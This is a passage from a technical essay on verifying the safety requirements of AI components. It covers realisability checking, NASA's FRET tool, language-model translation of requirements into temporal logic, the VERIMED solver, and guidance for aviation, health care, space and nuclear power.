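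Such proofs can mislead if the requirements for the parts cannot be met. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate class where this happened. Six teams of four students specified the control software for a simplified microwave oven, with one part for the heating element and another for the display. All six teams wrote formal requirements for both parts and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven, but only one team's formal requirements could be implemented.

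Another team required the remaining cooking time to decrease while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. If all these conditions hold at once, the time must both decrease and stay the same. The students' tool had a consistency check, but it passed these requirements because they can be met as long as the conditions never coincide. In effect, the check tested whether the component could work in some environment, but the students needed to know whether it could work in all of them.

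Gacek and colleagues then built a realisability check, which tests whether the component, after any permitted history, still has an acceptable response to every permitted input. If not, it prints a history that leaves the component without one. Their practical version can raise a false alarm. For example, if a counter must never be zero, the component can start it at one and keep it there, but the check also includes histories in which the counter reaches zero. No false alarms occurred in the published tests. The check produced a result for 18 of 20 sets of requirements, each in under two seconds, and found seven unrealisable.

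The check ran for 1,000 seconds without a result on the other two sets, both for the microwave's display. It found the remaining four teams' display requirements unrealisable. The undecided sets belonged to teams 2 and 6, but Gacek and colleagues describe a conflict in team 6's display requirements. That leaves only team 2's as probably realisable, although the tool never proved it.

The tool also found conflicts in professional work. In a flight control system with four redundant computers, one component had 17 requirements written in English. If the data link between the computers failed, the component had to set a signal multiplier to one. If the data link declared the component itself faulty, the component had to set the multiplier to zero. A failed link might wrongly declare the component faulty, and then both rules would apply. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those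 who translated them had noticed. The requirements lacked an assumption that a failed link does not declare the component faulty, and somebody would have to guarantee that this assumption holds.

A conflict the tool found in the requirements for a pain medication pump had a different cause, a mistake in translating the English text into formulas. The text required zero flow in two of the pump's modes. During a serious alarm, it required the flow never to exceed the low rate that keeps a vein open. Zero flow satisfies both requirements, but the formula for the alarm set the flow equal to the low rate, which conflicted with the zero-flow modes.

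### Structured sentences in FRET

Few engineers who write requirements know temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) therefore lets them write requirements in restricted English, which it translates into temporal logic formulas. A sentence can have up to six fields: the mode in which it applies, a condition, the component, a probability, the timing and the response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory.

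*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes four projects that used FRET to write requirements: 42 for an aircraft engine controller, 121 for a lung ventilator, 28 for an inspection rover and 20 for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. For the engine controller, an industrial partner had supplied 14 sentences and 20 test cases. The team ended up with three times as many requirements as sentences because the sentences left out details that the team could supply only by studying the test cases and talking to experts.

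FRET checks a set of requirements for conflicts by dividing it into groups of related requirements and passing each group to Kind 2, a model checker that can handle numbers as well as logic. A model checker is a program that explores the possible behaviour of a system. Kind 2 determines whether each group is realisable, and FRET reports which requirements conflict.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, give an example from a robot that helps people dress. When the robot loses track of the user, it must immediately stop moving. The FRET sentence is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". With shorter names, the formula is:

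G((!lost & X lost) → X stopped) & (lost → stopped)

The first part covers every step after the start at which tracking changes from working to lost. The second covers tracking that is already lost at the start. In both cases, the formula requires the robot to be stopped only at the step when the loss begins. A robot that paused for one step and then moved on, still without knowing where the user was, would comply. If the sentence began with "whenever" instead of "upon", the robot would have to stay still for as long as tracking was lost.

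"Immediately" also means the same step of the formula, so, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't show that a physical robot stops without delay. If an engineer leaves the timing field empty, FRET defaults to requiring the response only eventually, and a robot could comply by stopping an hour later. Four of the dressing robot's requirements have no stated timing.

### The dressing robot's requirements

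The dressing study started with 146 English requirements, which earlier researchers had derived from an analysis of human errors and robot faults. Turning them into FRET sentences took Chakraborty and colleagues ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. A FRET expert and the robot expert checked every sentence.

The result was 117 different sentences. Some original requirements contained several obligations, such as tracking the user, giving a warning and providing an emergency stop. Others were duplicates. Numbers from the robot expert's laboratory experience replaced vague words. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five steps in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which lets the robot overlook one possible collision in ten. The requirement now states this figure explicitly,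 but only the hazard analysis can show whether it is acceptable.

Kind 2 then checked each category of requirements separately:

| Category | Original requirements | FRET sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 48 | 42 | Four groups unrealisable at the first step; two timeouts; one crash of the checker |
| Communication and decision support | 42 | 35 | Two conflicts between requirements; further problems at the first step |
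| Team capabilities and authority | 34 | 20 | Three problems at the first step; several timeouts |
| Information sharing and awareness | 11 | 9 | No problem found |
| Control and coordination | 10 | 10 | Several problems at the first step |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | 1 | No problem found |

The problems at the first step arose because the requirements don't specify the robot's starting state. For example, one requirement might apply if tracking is already lost when the robot turns on, and another if the robot is already moving. Chakraborty and colleagues leave these gaps for later work.

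Both conflicts between requirements involve C02_a, which requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever the situation is ambiguous or risky. It conflicts with S02, which requires the robot to use more than one mode of input before confirming an incomplete spoken command, and with S03_b, which requires the same when background noise is loud. If someone gives an ambiguous command in a noisy room, the robot must confirm it immediately but must also use more than one mode of input first.

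The proposed repair changes C02_a so that the robot must use more than one mode of input before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. Chakraborty and colleagues ran the check again but do not report the result, so some conflicts may remain. The repair also weakens the requirement. The original required the robot to confirm the command, but the new version only sets a condition for confirming it, so a robot that never confirmed anything would comply. Two related requirements, on validating commands and on preventing unsafe ones, may cover this case, but a reviewer would have to check.

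The study could also have missed conflicts between categories. The 117 sentences form 6,786 pairs, and only about a quarter of these are within a single category. No check compared a safety requirement with a communication requirement, for example, although a requirement that the robot stop could easily conflict with one that it keep guiding the user.

The most serious limitation for AI components is that FRET removes probabilities before checking whether the set is realisable. Ten of the sentences contain a probability, including S02 and S03_b. A requirement to do something at least 90% of the time becomes a requirement to do it always, which can produce false conflicts. The two conflicts described above are probably real, though. If the robot always confirms at once, it breaks S02 every time the two situations begin together, which is far more than one time in ten.

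Removing probabilities can also hide a mismatch. Without their percentages, SMIRK's PER-2 and PER-4 would both forbid all misses, and the checker would report no conflict between them. Most performance requirements for learned components are probabilities, so engineers still have to compare them by arithmetic.

### Language models as translators

Ten weeks is a long time to spend on 146 sentences, and the work needs rare skills. An alternative is automatic translation, which has had mixed results. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that an older language-processing tool correctly translated 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch.

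In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models from 2025 translate 15 requirements from real documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. Newer models may do better, but if each translation independently has an 83% chance of being right, there is only a 9% chance of getting all the requirements right in a set of 13, the size of SMIRK's.

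All six models correctly translated a long requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened, because its wording closely matched the logic. They did worst on a short requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, with only 17% of translations correct. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did. Safety requirements often have this form. If "the driver may take their hands off the wheel except in fog" became a formula that permits hands-off driving when there is no fog, the formula would not forbid it in fog.

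A program can check a formula's grammar but not whether the formula means the same as the sentence it translates. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) measured both for robots that work with people. Of 72 formulas, 95.8% were grammatically correct but only 77.8% had the right meaning, so at least 13 were grammatically correct but had the wrong meaning. Of the study's 71 requirements, 19 were never translated because the formal model could not represent them or the checking tool could not handle them.

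### VERIMED

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a system that combines a language model with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Hall and Eiers tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated all the requirements into formulas using a fixed list of 85 variables, so that "venous pressure" had the same name everywhere.

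VERIMED finds ambiguous sentences by looking for disagreement between translations. The model translates each requirement five times, and the solver looks for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. Twelve of the 64 requirements produced such disagreements. For example, one rule applied to flows of "0 to 200" millilitres per minute and another to "200 to 400", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. Comparing what the formulas allow is better than comparing their text, because formulas with the same meaning can be written differently. This was part of the reason that GPT 5.2, the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, also varied its formulas the most.

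The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all their translations agreed. Agreement shows that the new sentences are clear, but the model may have chosen the wrong rule for a flow of 200, so the user has to review them. Repeated translation would also miss an error that the model makes every time, as might happen with the manual-override requirement. (Hall and Eiers report that only 44% of all pairs of translations agreed before the rewriting. This cannot be right, because the 52 requirements without disagreements would by themselves bring the figure to at least 81%.)

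The solver found that the full set was satisfiable and that none of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous. It flagged two requirements as redundant, meaning that the others already enforced them. One of these requires the machine to isolate the patient's blood filter if the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range. The solver treats it as redundant because another requirement tells the machine to keep the conductivity between 12.5 and 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre, and if the machine always does so, isolation is never needed. But the machine may fail to keep the conductivity in range, and an engineer who deleted the requirement would remove the protection against that failure. Hall and Eiers rightly treat redundancy as a prompt for review.

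The same mistake can happen with AI safety requirements. If one requires a camera component to detect every pedestrian and another requires a radar to brake for any pedestrian the camera misses, a solver may flag the radar requirement as unnecessary.

To measure how well VERIMED finds defects, Hall and Eiers planted one defect at a time in each of the 64 requirements, such as a changed limit or a wrong action. VERIMED detected 63 of them, all by comparing the altered requirement with the original. The consistency check detected none, because every altered set remained satisfiable. The comparison helps a team check whether an edit has changed a requirement's meaning. But a team writing requirements for the first time has no correct original to compare against, and the consistency check alone would have found none of the planted defects.

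VERIMED's consistency check also has the weakness that Gacek and colleagues found in 2015. It looks for one situation in which all the formulas are true, so it can pass two requirements that conflict only when their conditions coincide. A partial remedy would be to check, for each pair of conditional requirements, whether both conditions can occur together, first under the background facts alone and then with all the requirements added. If they can in the first case but not in the second, the requirements probably conflict. The 39 conditional requirements form 741 pairs, which a solver can easily check, though doing so by hand would be tedious.

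VERIMED doesn't represent time either. It turns a requirement that the blood pump stop and remain stopped into a statement about the current moment, so it cannot distinguish a pump that stays off from one that restarts a second later. The dressing robot's formula similarly allows the robot to start moving again.

VERIMED's solver was most useful when it gave specific examples. Hall and Eiers asked the language model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback, the model answered 55.4% correctly after several attempts. This rose to 80.0% when the feedback listed the requirements its answer had violated, and to 98.5% when the feedback also included a concrete situation in which the answer failed. The solver checked these answers against the translated requirements, so a translation error would also affect the scores. Engineers are likely to benefit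 from examples too, because "sign ahead, image rejected" is easier to act on than a message that requirements 1 and 2 are incompatible.

### What the solver has no information about

A solver works only with the formulas it receives. In the first section's example, the stop-sign component had to report every sign at 40 metres but only signs at least 25 pixels wide. The solver would find this conflict only if somebody added the camera equation, in which a sign's width in pixels equals 750 divided by its distance in metres. Without that equation, distance and width are unrelated variables, and the solver can assign a width of 25 pixels to a sign at 40 metres.

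Variable names cause similar problems. If one requirement refers to "pedestrian" and another to "person", the solver treats them as separate variables unless an engineer specifies how they relate. Chakraborty and colleagues had this problem with "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe". In their requirements, a correct value also had to be valid and accurate, but FRET had no way to record this. They also found that a requirement to listen for the user's speech and a requirement to stop the robot's own audio when the user spoke became the same formula. An engineer who deleted the first as a duplicate would lose the obligation to listen.

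For a learned component, the most important variable usually has no definition. In a formula such as G(pedestrian → brake), "pedestrian" is either true or false at each step, and the solver tries both values. It has no information about which images contain a pedestrian, or whether the word covers a person in a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a parked car or a face on a poster. The solver can show that braking for pedestrians conflicts with another rule, but not that the component will brake for the right people. That depends on the partial specifications, labelling instructions and images that developers use to define the word.

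## The same check in aviation, health care, space and nuclear power

Engineers outside the car industry rarely have a document called a technical safety concept, but they still need something higher-level to check the AI requirements against. In aviation this is a set of system requirements, and in health care it is closer to a description of how patients are treated, so the two fields need different people to do the checking.

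### Civil aviation

Aircraft makers derive requirements for each system from those for the whole aircraft, and then assign some of them to the AI component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects them to check these requirements (or "validate" them, in aviation's terms) with the methods they already use for other systems. For product certification, the concept paper that EASA issued in March 2024 points to ARP4754B, which is published in Europe as ED-79B. The paper then adds objectives for learned components:

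1. Write the component's requirements, including those for safety, security and interfaces. They must also cover the detection of inputs unlike those the component was designed for.
2. Define the component's operational design domain, and trace its parameters to the operating conditions of the surrounding system.
3. Write the data requirements, including how people should label the data and how independent the test data must be of the training data.
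4. Describe a preliminary architecture.
5. Validate all of these.

The data team then works from the validated requirements. EASA anticipates that experts who integrate the affected system and experts who develop the component will review the operating conditions. They check that the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them are correct and complete, and that the operating conditions are consistent with what the component is required to do.

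An AI component need not be designed for the same range of conditions as the system it belongs to. Suppose a landing aid must work in visibility down to 550 metres, but its camera component is designed only for 1,000 metres or more. EASA allows the component's range to be narrower, but a reviewer would have to check that a requirement covers what the landing aid does between 550 and 1,000 metres. In exceptional cases, the component's range may be wider than the system's, because training on harder conditions can improve performance in ordinary ones.

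EASA also suggests that engineers could stop refining the domain once the model meets some of its performance requirements. This is practical, but a team could then narrow the domain until a weak model passes. Tracing each parameter to the system's operating conditions exposes such narrowing, because the excluded conditions remain in the higher-level document.

Aviation is stricter than ISO/PAS 8800 about requirements that arise during development and have no parent requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers trace such a requirement to a possible cause of poor performance. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to pass every such requirement to the system engineers and the safety assessment, and to document its effect on both. For example, a data team might add a requirement to reject images blurred by vibration. This would make the detector more accurate, but pilots could lose its help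 in turbulence, and the data team may not know how serious that would be.

The objectives give little detail on how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into documents for the component. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should *not* be used for, which a list of required functions may not show.

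### Aviation rules still in draft

The concept paper is guidance. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

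In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). Their progress report, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), recorded about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development that month, and neither organisation appears to have published the standard by December.

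The draft covers only models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in use. It also excludes any component that a hazard assessment puts at development assurance level A or B. Aviation assigns these levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Pai's warning system for taxiing would qualify because the earlier analysis rated its failures as minor, which corresponds to level D. The draft would probably exclude a component that an automatic landing depended on.

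SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This description is adequate only if the thresholds cover everything that matters, including how long an error can last, which the lane-centring model's thresholds did not limit.

### Health care and the clinical pathway

In health care, the nearest equivalent to a technical safety concept is a description of the clinical pathway, the sequence of tests, decisions and treatments a patient goes through. It shows who acts on the AI component's output and who might catch a mistake. English health-service standards also call for a clinical safety case, the argument that a product is safe enough to use with patients.

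*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports that requirements often omitted pathways. The researchers, some of them from NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers to compare their practice with AMLAS. One manufacturer's component helps radiologists decide whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. The other's identifies patients at high risk of needing emergency care so that staff can coach them. Both manufacturers set limits on performance and robustness, but neither explicitly derived them from safety requirements for the wider system. The mammography company found it hard to separate better performance from better safety.

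An invented example shows why they need separating. Suppose a screening pathway must find 90% of cancers, a radiologist finds 75%, and the clinic recalls every woman whom either the radiologist or the component flags. If the component were the only reader, it would have to find 90% of cancers. As a second reader, it has to find only 60% of those the radiologist misses:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90

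A requirement to find 60% of all cancers would be too weak. A component could satisfy it by finding 70% of the cancers the radiologist finds and 30% of those the radiologist misses, and the pathway would then find only 82.5% of all cancers. If the clinic instead sent disagreements to a third reader, the requirement would change again, because that reader might overrule a correct flag.

The mammography company checks its component at each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. One of its measures is the cancer detection rate, usually given as cancers found per 1,000 women screened. This rate depends on how common cancer is among the women as well as on the component, so no component could meet a requirement to find 6 cancers per 1,000 women at a site where 5 in 1,000 have cancer.

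The second manufacturer had two limits that are hard to reconcile. It wanted no missed patients for extreme events such as death, and an "area under the curve" above 0.80. (The paper prints "0.80%", which would be a hundred times too low.) This area is the probability that the model gives a random patient who will need emergency care a higher risk score than a random patient who will not. Like mean average precision, it doesn't set a cut-off score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.80 must also flag about 87% of the patients who will not need emergency care to find 99% of those who will. Deaths may be easier to predict than other emergencies, but meeting the 0.80 limit would not show that.

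Two companies are a small sample, and three of the paper's six authors worked for health technology companies, so the review is better evidence that these gaps occur than of how common they are. Laher and colleagues conclude that AMLAS is useful in health care but needs a supplement. They want more guidance on where clinicians should take part, how to link the component to a safety assessment of the wider system, and the danger of treating good metrics as proof of safety.

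### Asking clinicians about an infusion pump

A demonstrator project at the University of York considered an autonomous infusion pump that would control the flow of drugs to patients in intensive care. The university's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends simulation or interviews with the people affected, both to identify requirements and to check them, though not as the only method. Clinicians can respond to a proposed design for the pump's controls and alerts before developers train a model.

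Many of the resulting requirements apply to the staff. Clinicians must keep their core skills so that they can take over when the pump fails, and they need training in the limits of AI so that they do not rely on it too much. If a pump's safety case relies on a nurse to correct a wrong dose, it holds only if these requirements are met. Injecting errors into a simulation of the pump alone would be unlikely to reveal them.

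The pump must also keep clinicians aware of what it is doing without overloading them with alerts. These two requirements can conflict, and nobody can tell when they do without a numerical limit on alerts. The right limit depends on the ward. In a unit with 12 beds and four pumps per bed, one needless alert per pump every six hours adds up to eight an hour. A limit for a single pump could look reasonable and still overload the staff, so the requirement should set a limit per nurse or per ward and derive the pump's limit from it.

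### Space

European space projects have no fixed equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800 to check against. The *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023) is a public-review draft from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space agencies and industry. It explains that existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and are not adapted to learned ones. It also reports that neither the European Space Agency nor NASA had standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

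The draft gives guidelines on data, model development, testing and qualification of the whole system, but has no separate chapter on checking requirements. Most of the relevant material is in its system-level methods. One is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and rate the consequences. Another is a safety cage around the learned component, which is meant to keep the system out of catastrophic states and is similar in purpose to SMIRK's.

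ECSS's draft handbook excludes only Category A software, the most critical category, while the aviation draft excludes its two highest levels. A space project could therefore follow the handbook for a function at the second-highest level of criticality, though it would have to supply more of the argument itself.

University of York researchers have also used AMLAS for a component that detects wildfires from a satellite. Its hazards include missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place. Both lead to requirements quite unlike those for a car, as these invented figures illustrate. If a satellite passes over a forest every six hours and the component misses one fire in ten on each pass, a tenth of warnings will be at least six hours late, even if misses are independent. A car's camera would take another image within a tenth of a second. From an altitude of 500 km, an error of 0.1 degrees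 in the camera's measured direction shifts the reported position of a fire directly below by about 870 metres. A limit on position error therefore needs a matching requirement for the equipment that measures where the satellite is pointing.

### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to consider how ONR's regulation could safely allow AI. The resulting report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is advisory. Adelard recommends analysing the hazards of the complete system before those of the AI component, and expects the safety case to depend mainly on how well the system tolerates the component's failures. The safety case for the complete system therefore serves the same purpose as the technical safety concept.

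Adelard advises against absolute requirements. That advice would rule out SMIRK's requirement to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". An achievable requirement states the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which may vary with the consequences of an error. For example, a component that looks for structural defects in images might have to find large defects more reliably than small ones, and false alarms may be more acceptable than misses.

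The justification must also cover what the component does with inputs outside its training data, and every output it could produce. If another part of the system can keep those outputs within known safe limits even when the component fails, engineers may be able to justify using the component without showing that it is always right.

British nuclear operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the check includes a comparison with doing the job without AI. Adelard warns that recovering from a failure can be more hazardous than the task the AI was meant to take over. Suppose an inspection robot spares workers 1 millisievert of radiation per visit, but retrieving it when it gets stuck exposes them to 20 millisieverts. If it gets stuck on more than one visit in 20, it increases the total dose. The limit on how often it can get stuck therefore depends on the retrieval dose,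 which a requirement about image recognition would not cover.

An AI monitor that checks for a fault every minute, with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 checks, would raise about 53 false alarms a year. Adelard notes that more needless shutdowns may cancel out the benefit of detecting faults earlier.

At the next level down, engineers can write requirements for the training data and the learning algorithm, but Adelard considers it challenging, "if not impossible", to show that these are sufficient to meet the component's requirements. Reviewers can still find data requirements that are plainly insufficient, as with the labelling boxes in Hawkins's example.

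### Documents for every sector

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), relates AI to IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. It is a technical report, so it provides information for engineers but does not set requirements. It lists the lack of a specification in advance as one of the problems of verifying AI.

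The seriousness of this problem depends on what the component does. According to an ISO/IEC report, engineers can show that a model is compatible with safety requirements when a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, but this is hard otherwise. For example, a battery's charge follows known physics, but there is no such relationship for recognising a pedestrian. Where engineers cannot show compliance with existing standards directly, the report divides the AI system's realisation into three stages and discusses how to derive acceptance criteria for them.

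ISO and IEC planned a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that an assessor could check a project against.

The draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Voting on the final draft ended in September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee in October and was still unpublished in April 2026. It allows formal methods from early in development but simulation only after developers have a prototype. Taken literally, this would rule out simulating a component before anyone has built it. A program that injects the permitted errors could count as a prototype, but a team that relies on such a program should explain to its assessor what it represents.

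The table compares the four sectors. The entries for space and nuclear power reflect guidance or advice, not binding rules.

| Sector | What the AI requirements are checked against | Who checks | Main methods | What to show before development proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | System requirements, architecture and safety assessment | Experts in the system and in the component | ARP4754B methods; review of operating conditions | Validated requirements for the component and its data |
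| Health care in England | Clinical pathway and clinical safety case | Manufacturer, with clinicians | Expert review; simulation; interviews | Under AMLAS, an argument that the requirements are adequate |
| Space in Europe | The project's own specifications and safety analysis | Set by each project | Failure mode and effects analysis; analysis of the safety cage | Set by each project |
| Nuclear power in Britain | Safety case for the complete system | Operator, with assessment by ONR | Hazard analysis of the system, then of the component | Stated input range, acceptable performance and a safe response to failures |

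## Deciding to begin design, and reopening the requirements afterwards

The people responsible for the safety of the whole system will have to compensate for whatever the AI component cannot do, so they should decide, after the checks, whether the AI team may start choosing a model and collecting data. To decide, they need a record of what each check found and what it left unresolved.

### The verification record

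The table shows an invented record for the stop-sign camera in the first section.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement and version | Detection range, version 3: report each stop sign at least 40 metres before the line |
| Method | Inspection, with a recalculation of the stopping distance |
| Reviewer and independence | A brake engineer from outside the AI team |
| Finding | Version 2 required 30 metres, but the car needs 39.1 metres to stop |
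| Correction | The author changed 30 metres to 40, and the brake engineer confirmed the change |
| Open assumption | The brakes act within 0.5 seconds |
| Owner and deadline | The brake supplier, before the data team begins recording |

The version number matters because a review of version 2 is not evidence for version 3. The reviewer's role helps a reader judge which problems the reviewer could have caught. A brake engineer is likely to notice a short stopping distance but may miss an ambiguous accuracy metric.

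Borg and colleagues kept much of this information for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system. They recorded the inspectors' findings in protocols, made each correction traceable in the project's public version history, and then froze the requirements as a baseline. But their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, so the project removed most traces of who contributed what. Outside readers therefore cannot tell how independent each inspector was. A company with the same worry could publish the reviewers' roles and keep their names in an internal file.

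Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe a template they applied at Wayve, whose driving system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. A "requirement health report" summarises the state of trace links, requirement coverage, the effects of changes, and who has approved what. The template includes a CV for each vehicle tester and a separate check that the tester is suitably qualified. Similar evidence about reviewers would make a verification record more convincing.

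### The AMLAS argument

In AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method, the record becomes evidence in a safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues provide a template for the part of the argument about requirements. The template's top claim has two branches, one for whether the requirements are right and the other for whether the model meets them.

| Part of the argument | What developers put there | Ready before design? |
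|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it | The two claims below | No |
| Justification for the translation | How they turned real-world needs into machine-learning requirements, and which allocated requirements these do not fully cover | Yes |
| Validity claim: the machine-learning requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones | Results of reviews or simulations, and a justification for the choice of method | Yes |
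| Satisfaction claim: the model meets the machine-learning requirements | A claim and test results for each performance and robustness requirement, with supporting arguments about the data and the training | No |

A decision to begin design can therefore rest only on the validity claim and the two justifications. The first justification also reveals requirements that a model cannot meet by itself. For example, meeting a time limit on each detection depends on the car's computer as well as the network, so developers have to pass that requirement back to the system safety process.

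The template has one box for the evidence of validity, which either a thorough inspection report or a one-page note would fill. SMIRK's box contains the results of the inspection that missed the gap between 80 and 94 metres. An assessor has to read the underlying record to judge the claim.

The argument also assumes that the system safety process has identified the right allocated requirements. If the allocated requirement were 30 metres, an AI safety requirement of 30 metres would count as valid even though the car would overrun the line. Hawkins and colleagues leave this assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

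Chen and colleagues warn that engineers sometimes draw such diagrams only to document decisions they have already made. An assessor can detect this by comparing dates, since evidence of validity that is newer than the trained model cannot have informed the decision to build it. In their own framework, which is based on a method called Assurance 2.0, engineers also write down objections to each claim and must either answer each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. One objection to the 40-metre rule might be that the car brakes less well on a wet road.

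### What may stay open

AMLAS requires developers to state their assumptions but does not specify which ones they must confirm before design. One practical test is to assume the least favourable plausible answer to an open question. If the component's role, the architecture and the data plan would all still work, the question can stay open when design begins.

For example, if the brake delay might be 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5, the team can require 42 metres, which is enough for the longer delay, and begin design. Beginning is riskier if nobody knows whether the car will also have a map of stop signs. Without the map, the camera component would be the only protection against a missed sign, and its permitted miss rate might be many times lower.

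| Settle before design | May stay open, with an owner and a deadline |
|---|---|
| The hazards and the allocated safety requirements | The type of model |
| A limit on each dangerous kind of error, per encounter or per hour | How to divide that limit among individual images |
| The range of speeds, weather and light, in measurable terms | Which of those conditions will prove hardest |
| What the rest of the system does when the component fails | Exact values for which the team has assumed the worst plausible case |
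| Any known conflict between requirements | The number of images needed for each condition |

Software engineers use "requirements debt" to mean shortcuts in requirements that make later work harder. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) applies the term to perception systems in industry. An open item with no owner or deadline is likely to become requirements debt, because the data team will have to guess the answer and may not record the guess.

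### What becomes known only after training

The main objection to settling requirements first is that nobody knows how accurate a learned component can be, or where it will fail, before it is trained. A threshold set before training may be unachievable or needlessly lax, and careful checking cannot reveal this.

The standards partly allow for this. According to Hawkins, one objective of ISO/PAS 8800 is to refine the AI safety requirements using what the team learns from development and testing. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, the team also describes the operating conditions in more detail as it learns which of them affect the component. ISO 21448 has a similar loop, in which an unacceptable risk leads the team to change the function and update its requirements. Technical safety requirements and system design also influence each other in conventional vehicles, so the problem is not unique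 to AI.

SMIRK shows how much a team can learn late. Borg and colleagues built prototypes before they wrote the first requirements specification, and found that this sped up the later safety work. They checked the 93% accuracy threshold in a feasibility study and again in system tests. They set the detector's confidence cut-off to give a false positive rate of 0.1% per image on the development data, the limit in PER-3, but the rate on the internal test data was 0.42%.

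During development, the team also found that the anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range. They compared four minimum distances and decided to use the detector only for objects at least 10 metres away, a figure nobody could have predicted by reviewing the requirements.

An early check can still be useful even though requirements will change. It can establish safety needs that don't depend on which network the makers train, such as the distance a car needs to stop. The team can agree at the same time on how it may later change the requirements. Otherwise, when a model falls short, the easiest remedy is to lower the threshold to whatever the model achieved.

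The SMIRK team kept its false-positive limit at 0.1% even though the detector alone missed it. The anomaly detector, which was already part of the design, brought the rate down to 0.012%. Shahbeigi and colleagues, by contrast, relaxed their lane-centring accuracy requirement from 0.973 to 0.889.

The same thing can happen without anyone changing a number if the requirement is vague. Paterson and colleagues explain that if haze in normal operation is not expected to exceed 0.5, the highest level at which the traffic-sign detector meets its limit, developers may argue that the detector is robust. The argument is sound if somebody has already measured how thick the fog gets on the intended roads. But if the requirement only covers fog up to "high", the team can decide after the test that "high" means 0.5.

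A rule for changes could have three parts:

- The team must justify a weaker limit by a change outside the component, such as better brakes, a second sensor or a lower top speed.
- The person responsible for the technical safety concept approves it.
- The team writes down the new limit and the calculation behind it before running the next test.

A reviewer can then ask whether the team could have written the justification without knowing the model's score. "The car now has a radar that detects the same obstacle" passes this test, while "0.889 is a practical lower bound" does not.

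The rule protects people only if the original number came from a risk calculation. SMIRK's 93% did not, so the feasibility study could show that a detector would reach 93%, but not that a car using it would be safe.

### Changing a requirement

Developers may need to reopen a requirement even when no test has failed. For example, a supplier may report a longer brake delay, or the developers may need to shrink the network to fit the car's computer. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, which can reduce the network's accuracy.

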